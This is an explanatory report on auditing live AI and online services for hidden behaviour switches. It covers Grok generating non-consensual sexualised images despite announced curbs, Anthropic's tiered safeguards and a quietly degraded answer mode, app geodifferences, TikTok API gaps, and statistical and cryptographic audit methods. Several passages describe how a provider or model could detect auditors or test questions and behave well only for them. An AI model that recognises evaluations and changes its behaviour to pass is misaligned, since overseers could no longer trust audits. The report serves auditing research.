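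xAI first limited the feature by payment. On Friday 9 January, Grok began telling X users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. A Reuters reporter asked Grok on X to put him in a bikini, and it replied that he would need a subscription. RNZ (2026), which carried the report, noted that the separate Grok app still generated images for people without one. Belanger wrote the same day that the paywall did not block free image editing. The reporter's test was accurate for the route he tried, but anyone who took that refusal as a description of Grok would have been wrong.

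Five days later, on 14 January, X's safety team announced two measures, which DW quotes. The first stopped the Grok account from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. It applied to all users, and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirmed that this included premium subscribers, who had kept access the week before. The second, a regional limit, stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

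That wording names no countries, so users could not tell from it which rules applied. Such a block also depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. An inspector in a country with a ban could find that Grok refused every request, while someone abroad generated images of that country's citizens. Both measures concerned Grok on X, although RNZ had already pointed out that the separate app worked differently.

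xAI was clearly responding to outside pressure. *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that California's attorney general had opened an investigation by then, and that several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries of their own.

Outsiders soon found that the new limits did not fully work. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank had found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January. This finding is only loosely related to the new rules, which covered images of real people.

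Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more direct test. Nine reporters gave Grok prompts, sometimes warning it that the person in the photograph did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

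The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards were improving. If the two sets of prompts were equally demanding, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. The high rate in both rounds is much stronger evidence that the safeguards were failing.

Particle.news also reports that X had announced curbs on public posts while the private chatbot still produced prohibited images. An inspector who watched only Grok's public replies would have seen more improvement than there was. X may have started with public posts because journalists and regulators could see them, or because public images spread further and humiliate people more widely. The Indian news site MediaNama found that the limits also varied between paying accounts, which looks more like the result of a badly built filter than a deliberate choice.

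Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also opened an investigation in response to widespread reports of sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October, nine months after the limits came in.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic openly gives different customers different safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is more permissive in those areas.

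The arrangement began with the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Filters flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, but flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5.

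At the June launch, Anthropic said that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users. Most requests about biology or chemistry triggered the fallback, so a biologist who paid for Fable 5 may have spent much of the day using Opus 4.8 instead, while a novelist might never have been switched to it. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biology researchers, which would turn off the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones on.

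The visible safeguards respond to risk and Anthropic declared them, so they are not a defeat device in Ferrara's sense. However, an outside tester cannot check everything that matters.

Published scores may come from a configuration the tester doesn't have. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists 76.3% on a cybersecurity test and 85.1% on a protein-design task, but labels both as Mythos 5.2 results. The page gives both models' scores on a test of general scientific work, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. The two perform almost equally well on ordinary work, but a Fable customer who tried to reproduce the cybersecurity result would probably get answers from Opus.

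A safety score can have a similar problem. In June, Anthropic reported that its filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. For those tests, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests outright, but in the app, Opus 4.8 would have answered them instead. The result therefore shows that Fable 5 gave no help, but not how much help an app user would have received in total.

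The filters can also change while the product's name stays the same. Soon after the launch, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the technique that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. Test results from early June would no longer describe Fable 5 in July. In this instance, government scrutiny changed the safeguards for the public as well as for the government.

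The safeguard that Anthropic at first kept invisible covered requests such as building the systems used to train large models or designing AI chips, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2026). *Claude Fable5 is allowed to sabotage your app if you're a competitor* points out that after a bad answer, a user could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the restriction had taken effect.

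Testing would probably not have revealed the safeguard. If it affected 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated, a tester who sent 1,000 random requests from ordinary traffic would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and nothing in the answer would have shown that it was active. A tester who already suspected the safeguard could have focused on AI research questions, but people suspected it because they had read about it in the system card.

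Anthropic now gives a visible notice in these cases too. When no notice appears, the tester has to take the company's word that the expected model answered, unless a statistical test can identify the model from its output. Testers also cannot examine Mythos anonymously, because they have to identify themselves to Anthropic when they apply for access. Anthropic could in principle treat a tester's account differently from those of other approved customers, though there is no evidence that it does.

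A developer can also keep a version for itself. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected in June that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same. Outsiders can buy Fable and apply for Mythos, but they have no comparable way to examine what Anthropic's own researchers use.

### Disclosure, harm and scrutiny

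All three companies disclosed something, but some disclosures were more useful than others. Anthropic announced its two tiers prominently, but readers had to search its system card to learn of the hidden limit, and Meta's fine print to understand the Maverick score. Outsiders found both of those differences by reading, but they had to test Grok to find that it did not follow the limits xAI had announced. A regulator who relied on disclosure alone would have caught the problems at Meta and Anthropic but missed the one at xAI.

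The companies also differed in who received the riskier system. Anthropic gives it to organisations it has vetted. xAI limited it first to people who paid and then to people in countries without a ban, but neither criterion does much to predict whether someone will misuse it. xAI said the payment rule was meant to discourage abuse, and it may deter some anonymous users, but a subscriber can still make an undressed image of a classmate. Maverick's two versions differed mainly in how much people liked their answers, so the likely harm was that developers chose one version because of the other's score.

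Maverick's case has the closest link to a test, because Meta entered a version tuned for human preference in a contest that measures human preference. However, members of the public judged the contest, and no official approval depended on their votes. Grok's case involved regulators and serious harm, but xAI announced that it would apply the limits by country, and they covered ordinary users in those countries as well as officials. Nine reporters also easily found the behaviour that remained, which would be strange if xAI had been trying to deceive inspectors.

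None of these cases is evidence that an AI developer has switched off a harmful behaviour for a regulator while leaving it on for the public. The nearest proven example is still Uber's. An AI company could do the same with a rule that routes a few accounts to a different model. This would leave fewer traces than Uber's cancelled rides did, because the regulator would get prompt, sensible answers and have nothing to report.

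## Comparing live services across accounts, places and dates

A regulator that sees a service only through its own account has nothing to compare the answers with. Auditors usually solve this by sending the same requests by two routes, such as two accounts, countries, interfaces or dates, and keeping everything else the same. Volunteers did this with Instacart when they opened the same shop's page at the same moment, and Portland did something similar with its street and airport inspections.

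Online services also vary in ordinary use. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, and a news page changes during the day. The auditor therefore needs a baseline, usually made by sending the same request several times by the same route. A difference between two routes is worth investigating only if it is clearly larger than the differences within one route.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator suspects that an AI company gives safer answers to the regulator's official account than to the public. The regulator has someone buy an ordinary account, sends the same 100 risky questions through both accounts, and records whether each answer is a refusal. The regulator knows that about 5 of the 100 results change when it asks the questions twice on the same account.

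If the company treats the two accounts alike, the number of questions on which they disagree, *X*, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k).

The average is five disagreements, and ten or more would occur only 2.8% of the time, so the regulator might treat ten as an alarm. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues set their threshold the same way in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. If the company really does switch its answer on a tenth of the questions, the expected disagreement rate rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%. The regulator then has a 91% chance of seeing at least ten disagreements.

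Suppose the regulator repeats the comparison in 20 countries on 10 dates. Over these 200 comparisons, an honest company would set off five or six false alarms on average, and the chance of no alarms is about 0.3%. Some countries would look worse than others only by chance, so a report that named them would be misleading.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. Here that lowers the rate from 5% to 0.025%, which raises the threshold to 15 disagreements. The chance of any false alarm in the whole audit falls below 3%, but the chance of catching the real switch in a given comparison falls from 91% to 43%.

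The regulator could instead keep the threshold at ten and repeat every comparison that sets off an alarm. An honest company would fail both rounds in about 0.16 of the 200 comparisons on average, while a real switch would set off the alarm in both rounds 82% of the time, provided it was still on for the second. If the company had used the switch for a single day, the second round would find nothing and the regulator would probably dismiss the first result as chance.

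These figures also assume that disagreements are independent. A server fault in one country could cause twenty at once.

### Android apps in 26 countries

For *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps* (2022), Kumar, Virkud and colleagues tried to download 5,684 popular apps from Google Play in 26 countries in June 2020. They used ten phones and one Google account for each country, and sent the phones' traffic through rented servers there. Before starting, they checked that Google Play showed the same listings through rented servers as through home internet connections.

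Developers update apps often, so a version downloaded in Canada on Monday might differ from one downloaded in Kenya on Thursday only because an update came out in between. The researchers watched the store for 31 days and found that about 1.1% of apps changed on an average day. They then downloaded the apps in batches, getting each batch from every country within 24 hours.

They obtained 5,385 apps from at least one country, and 3,672 of these were unavailable in at least one other. Developers had blocked far more apps than governments had. Another 596 apps, some of which were also blocked in places, came in different versions in different countries. That is 11.1% of the total, ten times the daily update rate. Among the apps they compared:

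- 127 asked for different permissions;
- 118 contained extra advertising trackers in some countries;
- 23 allowed unencrypted connections in some countries but not others.

One app requested access to the camera and the user's background location only in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iran and Tunisia. Other differences had an obvious legal explanation. For example, Google added clauses about European data protection law to the privacy policies of 71 apps in the EU.

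There was only one account per country, so some of the 596 differences may not be due to country. A staged rollout that reached the Kenyan account before the German one would also look like a difference between countries. The comparison with the daily update rate only partly rules this out, since a rollout can last longer than a day. A second account in each country would have shown how much versions vary within a country.

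The researchers also examined the apps without running them. *Code Speaks Louder*, a later study of 21,120 apps in ten countries, looked for differences in the apps' code. But downloaded code does not show how a developer has set the app's feature flags, because those settings stay on a server.

### Websites that recognise crawlers

Search engines learn what web pages contain by using crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically. Some sites show crawlers a harmless page and send human visitors to a scam, a practice called cloaking. In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016) studied how cloaking works. Most of them worked at Google, whose search results and ads were among the targets.

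Researchers bought ten cloaking programs, ready-made tools that detect a test and change what the visitor sees, from underground sellers at prices from $167 to $13,188. The programs recognised crawlers by their network address, by how their browser identified itself, or by whether they had arrived from a search page. One program included a list of more than 50 million addresses belonging to security companies, universities, hosting firms and others, which could have included the address of an auditor working from a university office.

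To catch such sites, the researchers visited each web address with 11 profiles, ranging from a simple crawler on Google's network to an Android browser on a mobile connection. Each profile visited three times, which showed how much the page changed for the same visitor. A classifier then compared the differences between profiles with the differences within them. On 94,946 labeled addresses, it detected 82% of the cloaked sites and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the normal ones.

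The researchers then tried it on 135,577 addresses from searches and ads for things like luxury brands and weight-loss products. It flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the ads. The researchers chose these terms because they attract fraud, so the rates are a poor guide to the web as a whole. If the error rate was the same as in the earlier test, about one in six of the flagged ads led to an honest page.

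Many of the false alarms came from poorly matched visits. The system didn't require all visits to a page to take place within a set time, so a site that changed its content between visits could look cloaked. Connection errors could also make a site look cloaked.

Repeated visits from one network address can also hide a switch. Two of the cloaking programs could show each address the scam page only once per set period, such as 24 hours, and the harmless page after that. An auditor who visits three times from one address to establish a baseline would see the scam at most once. Using a new address for each visit avoids this but costs more.

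### TikTok's research interface

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data, and TikTok does so through a research API. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues compared what the API returned with what people had seen. Most of the researchers worked at AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms.

TikTok users had donated records of about 260,000 videos from their feeds. The API at first returned no data for 70,239 of them, so the researchers looked for those videos on TikTok's public website. This is what they found:

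| Videos missing at first | Share of the 70,239 |
|---|---|
| Deleted, private or visible only to friends | 36% |
| Available from the API after further attempts | 18% |
| Public, but still missing from the API | 46% |

Most of the 18% were missing because of what looks like a software fault. The researchers had been requesting videos in batches of 100, and when a batch included a deleted video, the API sometimes left out public ones too.

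The 46% is about one in eight of all the donated videos. Some came from Canadian creators, whom the API excludes according to TikTok's documentation, and almost 10,000 were advertisements. The researchers could not explain about 15,000 videos, or just under 6% of the original collection. Some of these may show minors, whom the API also excludes, but a random check suggested that this was not the only reason.

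An earlier study, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), received at most 65% of the videos it requested. It treated the shortfall as a sign of how many videos were private or deleted, in line with TikTok's documentation. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues' check against the public site suggests that private and deleted videos probably explain only part of the shortfall.

The videos missing from the API included one, with more than 30 million views, in which TikTok's chief executive responded to a proposed American ban. They also included videos by Taylor Swift and many ads for mobile games and similar products. An attempt to avoid scrutiny might explain the first omission, but it is a less likely explanation for the others. The researchers made no accusation, and TikTok had not publicly explained the gaps when the study was published.

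Before treating a mismatch between a social media API and its website as evidence of dishonesty, an auditor has to find out how often an interface fails when nobody is manipulating it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues treat these APIs as the easy case for an auditor. They argue that the API and the website should match exactly, so any discrepancy would immediately signal intentional manipulation. The problem with batches shows that this claim is too strong.

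*WhichTok?* (2026) notes that researchers still report incomplete data from TikTok's API. It also notes that the API works independently of user accounts, so its data do not reflect how TikTok's algorithm selects videos for each person. Even with complete data, a regulator could not see what TikTok recommends to a particular user, such as a lonely teenager.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Comparing a service with its own past carries a different risk, that of mistaking a change in behaviour for a change in ability. The best-known example is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers such as 19,997 were prime, GPT-4 appeared to have become much worse.

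The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). Apparently neither version worked out the answer, and only the usual guess had changed. Someone who tested only composite numbers would have reported a large improvement.

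The study's programming test had a similar weakness. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* explains that the test checked whether the code ran but not whether it was correct. In June the models more often put formatting marks around their code, which could make a correct program fail the test.

Zou later told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse. The study did show that their answers had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) points out that such changes can break software built on a model, even if the model can still do the task when someone words the request differently.

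### Checking AI services every hour

Chen's team tested on two dates three months apart, so they could not have detected a change that was introduced and reversed between those dates. Later researchers have made testing cheap enough to repeat every hour.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it produces a token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because they depend slightly on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The researchers therefore average several replies from each period and calculate

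S = (1/n) × Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|,

where ā_i is the average log probability of token *i* and *n* is the number of different tokens. To see whether *S* is unusually large, they shuffle the "before" and "after" labels many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high.

In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where companies offer particular models) for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at a provider called Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. At another provider, Chutes, they found 11 across 71 endpoints, or about 0.8 per endpoint per year.

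The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supply log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs only the text of the reply. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If their scores are z₁ and z₂, and the other tokens are far behind, the chance of getting the first is

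P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 0.001, two tokens with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a shift of 0.001 in the gap between their scores changes the chances to 73% and 27%. If the first token had been a whole point ahead, the same shift would have made no visible difference. To find near-ties, the researchers send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. For most of the commercial services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

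Both methods are good at detecting changes to a model that everyone uses, including a brief change that is active during a check. They would miss a rule that affected only other accounts or only certain topics. A company could also easily recognise a customer who sends nothing but "x" every hour.

### Model Equality Testing

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can compare a service that offers the model with the original, instead of with the service's own past behavior. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

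1. Choose 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and ask the model to continue each one.
2. Run the published weights and collect about ten continuations per extract, each up to 50 tokens long.
3. Collect the same number from the commercial service, with the same settings.
4. Take two continuations of the same extract and count the positions where they have the same token. Do this for pairs from the published model, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.
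5. Add the averages for the first two kinds of pair and subtract twice the average for the mixed pairs. The result estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy.
6. Repeat the calculation many times with both samples taken from the published model, to see how large the distance gets by chance. If the service's distance is larger than nearly all of these, conclude that its output differs from the original's.

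Suppose two continuations from the published model match in 12 positions on average, two from the service match in 14, and a mixed pair matches in 11. The distance before scaling is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

The researchers tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some added hidden watermarks to their text, and others were quantised, which means storing the weights with less precision to save memory and money. With ten samples per prompt, the test detected the alterations a median of 77.4% of the time. It was better at detecting when someone had substituted a completely different model.

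"Model Equality Testing" reports tests of 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering versions of Meta's Llama. Each test cost a dollar or less, and 11 endpoints failed. The chosen false-alarm rate was 1%, so if every endpoint had served Meta's published models, fewer than one would have failed on average. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the output of one differed from that of Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

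Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication. Together had said publicly that it used quantisation, so either the endpoints in the study were not quantised or the test failed to detect it.

### How a provider could pass the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a company secretly uses a cheaper model and tries to avoid detection. Quantising the model was enough to defeat several detection methods. Classifiers that guessed from the text whether a model was quantised were right about half the time, no better than chance. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% and a quantised version scored 77.8%. Model Equality Testing detected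 quantisation of the smaller models less than 20% of the time.

The test did better with larger models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model and the rest came from the genuine one. A company could make detection harder still with a test-detecting switch that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model.

An honest provider can also fail these tests. The researchers sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how the chips do arithmetic. Log probabilities were the strongest evidence available from software, but a provider can stop supplying them. Cai and colleagues saw more promise in specialised hardware that certifies which model is running, though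 the provider has to agree to install it.

More recent tests address some of these problems. For auditing resellers of model access, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a statistical fingerprint for each of 16 models and can estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) extends this kind of audit to how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

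These tests all need a trustworthy reference. An auditor checking a reseller can use the developer's own service as the reference. If the weights are secret, an auditor checking the developer has no such reference and can only compare the service across accounts, places or dates.

### Cause, intent and harm

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection* reports that the faults went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It also describes three incidents that year in which altered system prompts reached Grok on X. xAI and one of its executives blamed rogue employees or bad updates. A statistical test could have detected any of these changes, but it would not have shown whether the cause was a faulty server or an employee's tampering. Two matched accounts could have received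 different answers from Claude just because their requests went to different machines.

Intent is even harder to establish. Kumar and colleagues list possible motives for blocking users by country, including data protection law, sanctions, revenue and censorship, and note that blocking may also be unintentional. The motives often overlap, and the researchers did not try to separate them for the apps they studied.

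A large difference may also be harmless. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on programming problems. Some services were far apart simply because they gave different wrong answers. Likewise, an extra permission may let an app use a phone's camera, but it doesn't show that the app ever did so.

A very harmful behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand can make almost no statistical difference. To find it, an auditor has to ask about the right subject and judge the answers for harm, which requires some idea of what the behaviour might be.

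## What an auditor can prove from queries

One harmful answer proves that a behaviour exists. If every answer is clean, the behaviour may still exist, but the auditor can calculate an upper limit on how common it is. The calculation assumes that the company treats the auditor like any other user. If the company doesn't, the auditor needs evidence from another source.

### Sampling a rare behaviour

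Suppose a company turns a harmful behaviour on for 2% of users, in one of ten equally large regions, on three days in every ten. Counting one user on one day as a user-day, the behaviour covers

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006,

or 0.06% of user-days. If an auditor checks *n* user-days at random and the behaviour covers a share *p* of them, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If *p* is 0.0006, 100 checks have a 6% chance of success, 1,000 have a 45% chance, and about 5,000 are needed to reach 95%. An auditor who has made *n* independent checks and found nothing can be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. For 5,000 clean checks that limit is 0.06%, which would still be 60,000 people a day on a service with 100 million daily users.

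The checks have to be independent, and that is hard to arrange. Repeated checks from one account are not independent, because the account normally stays in the same test group. A switch that follows the calendar also affects every account in the region on the same days. The same 5,000 checks can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| How the auditor spends 5,000 checks | Chance of meeting the behaviour |
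|---|---|
| A new account for each check, in all regions, 500 a day for ten days | 95% |
| 500 accounts in all regions, each checked on all ten days | 63% |
| 5,000 accounts in all regions, all on one day | 30% |
| 5,000 accounts in one region, 500 a day for ten days | 10% |
| One account, 500 times a day for ten days | 0.2% |

The single account has a 0.2% chance of being in the right group and the right region. After the first few days, further checks on it add nothing.

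If the company recognises all the auditor's accounts and turns the behaviour off for them, *p* is zero for the auditor and no number of checks will detect it. If it recognises nine accounts in ten, the auditor needs about 50,000 checks instead of 5,000. These figures also assume that the behaviour appears in every check made while it is on. If it appears in only one relevant answer in five, the auditor needs five times as many checks.

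*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that may change its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating a property such as fairness. With such a model, the answer to one question does not constrain the answer to any other.

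Outside information can still greatly reduce the number of checks needed. An auditor who learns from a former employee which region is affected needs about 500 checks there instead of 5,000 everywhere.

### How few answers a company has to change

Suppose the company knows which questions come from the auditor and can change its answers to them. In 2026 work on hiding audit questions, Godinot and colleagues calculated how much the company would have to change those answers to pass a fairness test. They had in mind cases like Meta's Ad Library, where the company could anticipate regulators' searches.

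Their test uses the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If *h* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and *A* marks the group a person belongs to, then

d = P(h = 1 | A = 1) − P(h = 1 | A = 0).

A bank that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a gap of 0.10. A bank fails the audit if the gap in the auditor's sample exceeds the auditor's tolerance, ε, in either direction.

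Changing one answer in a group of 200 people moves that group's approval rate by 1/200. A change therefore has most effect in the smaller group, whose size is n_min, and the company has to change at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up to a whole number. In Godinot and colleagues' example, the auditor sends 400 questions, half about each group, and the gap is 0.01 above the tolerance. The company needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

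If the tolerance is 0.05, the bank with the 0.10 gap has to change ten answers out of 400 to pass. If only 40 of the 400 questions concern women, two changes are enough, so an unbalanced sample makes cheating easier. In either case, the bank's real customers get the same decisions as before.

The auditor can fight back with canaries, questions to which it already knows the company's genuine answer. It might have got that answer from the company's public service, for example. Let *m* be the number of changed answers out of *n*, *k* the number of canaries, and *q* the chance that the company fails to tell a canary from the other questions. The chance that at least one canary exposes the deception is

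1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 50 canaries and a *q* of 0.8, the auditor has an 18% chance of catching the company that changed two answers in 400 and a 64% chance of catching the bank that changed ten. The auditor will probably miss a company that changes only a couple of answers, but a company that needs to change so few is close to complying.

### Why one interface is not enough

Canaries work because the auditor knows something they did not learn through the audit channel. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that no audit can expose a consistent deception without such knowledge.

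In this argument, the company knows the questions and the test, so if its genuine answers would fail, it can look for others that would pass. If no passing answers exist, every company would fail, honest or not, and the audit is useless. Otherwise, the company can send passing answers, and the auditor receives just what a compliant company might have sent. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company can choose those answers the same way. A careless company might still contradict itself, but the argument is about one that doesn't.

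They tested the idea in a simulation. A model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the simulated company changed some of its answers on the audit interface. Their fairness measure, μ, is the women's rate of positive predictions divided by the men's. It was 0.24, far below the required 0.8, a threshold that comes from an American rule on fair hiring. The company turned a share γ of the women's negative results into positive ones. If *Y* is the men's rate of positive predictions, the ratio the auditor sees rises to

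μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y.

Setting this equal to the threshold τ gives the share at which the company starts to pass:

γ₀ = (τ − μ) / (1/Y − μ).

For example, if half of the men get a positive prediction, the company has to change (0.8 − 0.24) / (2 − 0.24), or about 32%, of the women's negative results. The simulated company also began to pass at 32%.

The blind-spot formula above follows from an equation in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' appendix and ignores sampling error. It differs from the formula they print, which divides the auditor's margin of error by τ − 1/*Y*. Since *Y* is a rate, 1/*Y* is at least 1, so with a threshold τ of 0.8 the printed formula always gives a negative share, which is impossible.

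An auditor can compare some of the audit interface's answers with a second source, such as the website that ordinary users see, and count the mismatches. The two sources rarely match exactly. In a simulation, the audit interface gave each person's gender but the website showed only a first name, so the auditor had to guess gender from the name. The guesses were right 94.2% of the time.

With 127 cross-checks, guessing errors alone would cause about seven mismatches, and more than 12 would be unusual. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that 127 cross-checks, out of 750 total queries, gave a 70% chance of detecting the company at the point where it began to pass. Their formula predicts about 43 mismatches at that point and a detection rate of almost 100%, so 70% is the safer figure for planning. The reported rate reached 100% with about 340 cross-checks, but using more queries for cross-checking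 leaves fewer for measuring fairness.

The auditor must establish how accurate the guesses are without the company's help. If the company persuaded the auditor that the guesses were right only 66% of the time, 43 mismatches would look normal. The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the website, or it could give the same false answers there.

Even then, the test detects only widespread deception. If the company gave false answers in only 0.06% of cases, 127 cross-checks would have about a 7% chance of including one, and the auditor couldn't distinguish that false answer from a wrong guess.

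### Private knowledge of the right answers

An auditor with no second source may still know how a competent system should answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) examines an auditor who has secretly collected cases with correct answers. An honest company's model will make some mistakes on these cases, but a company that alters its answers to look fair will usually make more. The auditor accuses a company of manipulation if its error rate exceeds a set limit.

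The auditor must keep its cases and limit secret, because a company that knows them can choose answers that are fair enough and accurate enough to pass both tests. The method also works only if the correct answers show a gap between the groups. If they don't, changing answers to close the gap tends to bring them closer to the auditor's data, so the deception looks like an improvement in accuracy.

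In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, simulated companies could hide unfairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was nearly all the unfairness in their models. As the auditor's sample grew to 5,000 cases, the amount a company could hide shrank towards zero on the task of telling whether a celebrity was smiling. On the other tasks shown, some unfairness stayed hidden even with the largest samples. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so a company can pass off its altered answers as ordinary errors.

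### Hiding the questions

The auditor can also prevent the company from learning which answers count. Godinot and colleagues' protocol does this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without revealing which one:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a list of cases much longer than the audit needs.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a short digest that commits it to those answers.
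3. The auditor encrypts the position of the answer it wants. The company combines the encrypted request with the whole table of answers and returns an encrypted result, without learning the position.
4. The auditor decrypts the result and repeats the process for the other cases in its sample.

Each retrieval takes about a tenth of a second from a one-gigabyte table and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one, so the delay is not an obstacle.

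If the auditor of the bank with the 0.10 gap secretly picks 400 cases from a balanced list of 2,000, the bank no longer knows which ten answers to change. If it reduces the gap on the full list to exactly 0.05, it will fail about half the time, because the gap in a random sample will often be larger. It can lower that risk by removing the gap completely, but this means changing 100 answers, which is 5% of the list instead of 2.5%, and raises the chance that 50 canaries catch it from 64% to 87%. Even then it may fail, since a sample can show a gap when the full list has none.

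Godinot and colleagues calculated similar improvements for real datasets. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for racial bias in predictions about criminal defendants, and from 1.5% to 2.8% for a hate-speech dataset whose smaller group made up 8% of the cases. Detection roughly doubled where it started low, largely because the calculation assumes that the company wants to hide half its gap but removes all of it to be safe.

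The protocol does not hide the list from the company, so the company could run a fair model on all 2,000 cases and use an unfair one for its customers. Only the canaries could then reveal the substitution. Someone also has to be able to compel the company to answer the whole list.

### Proving which model answered

With the remedies so far, auditors look for signs of deception in the answers. A cryptographic proof could instead show which model produced them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

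Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a provable inference system, in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) put its overhead at 70 to 95 times. With that much overhead, a provider could prove selected replies but hardly all of them.

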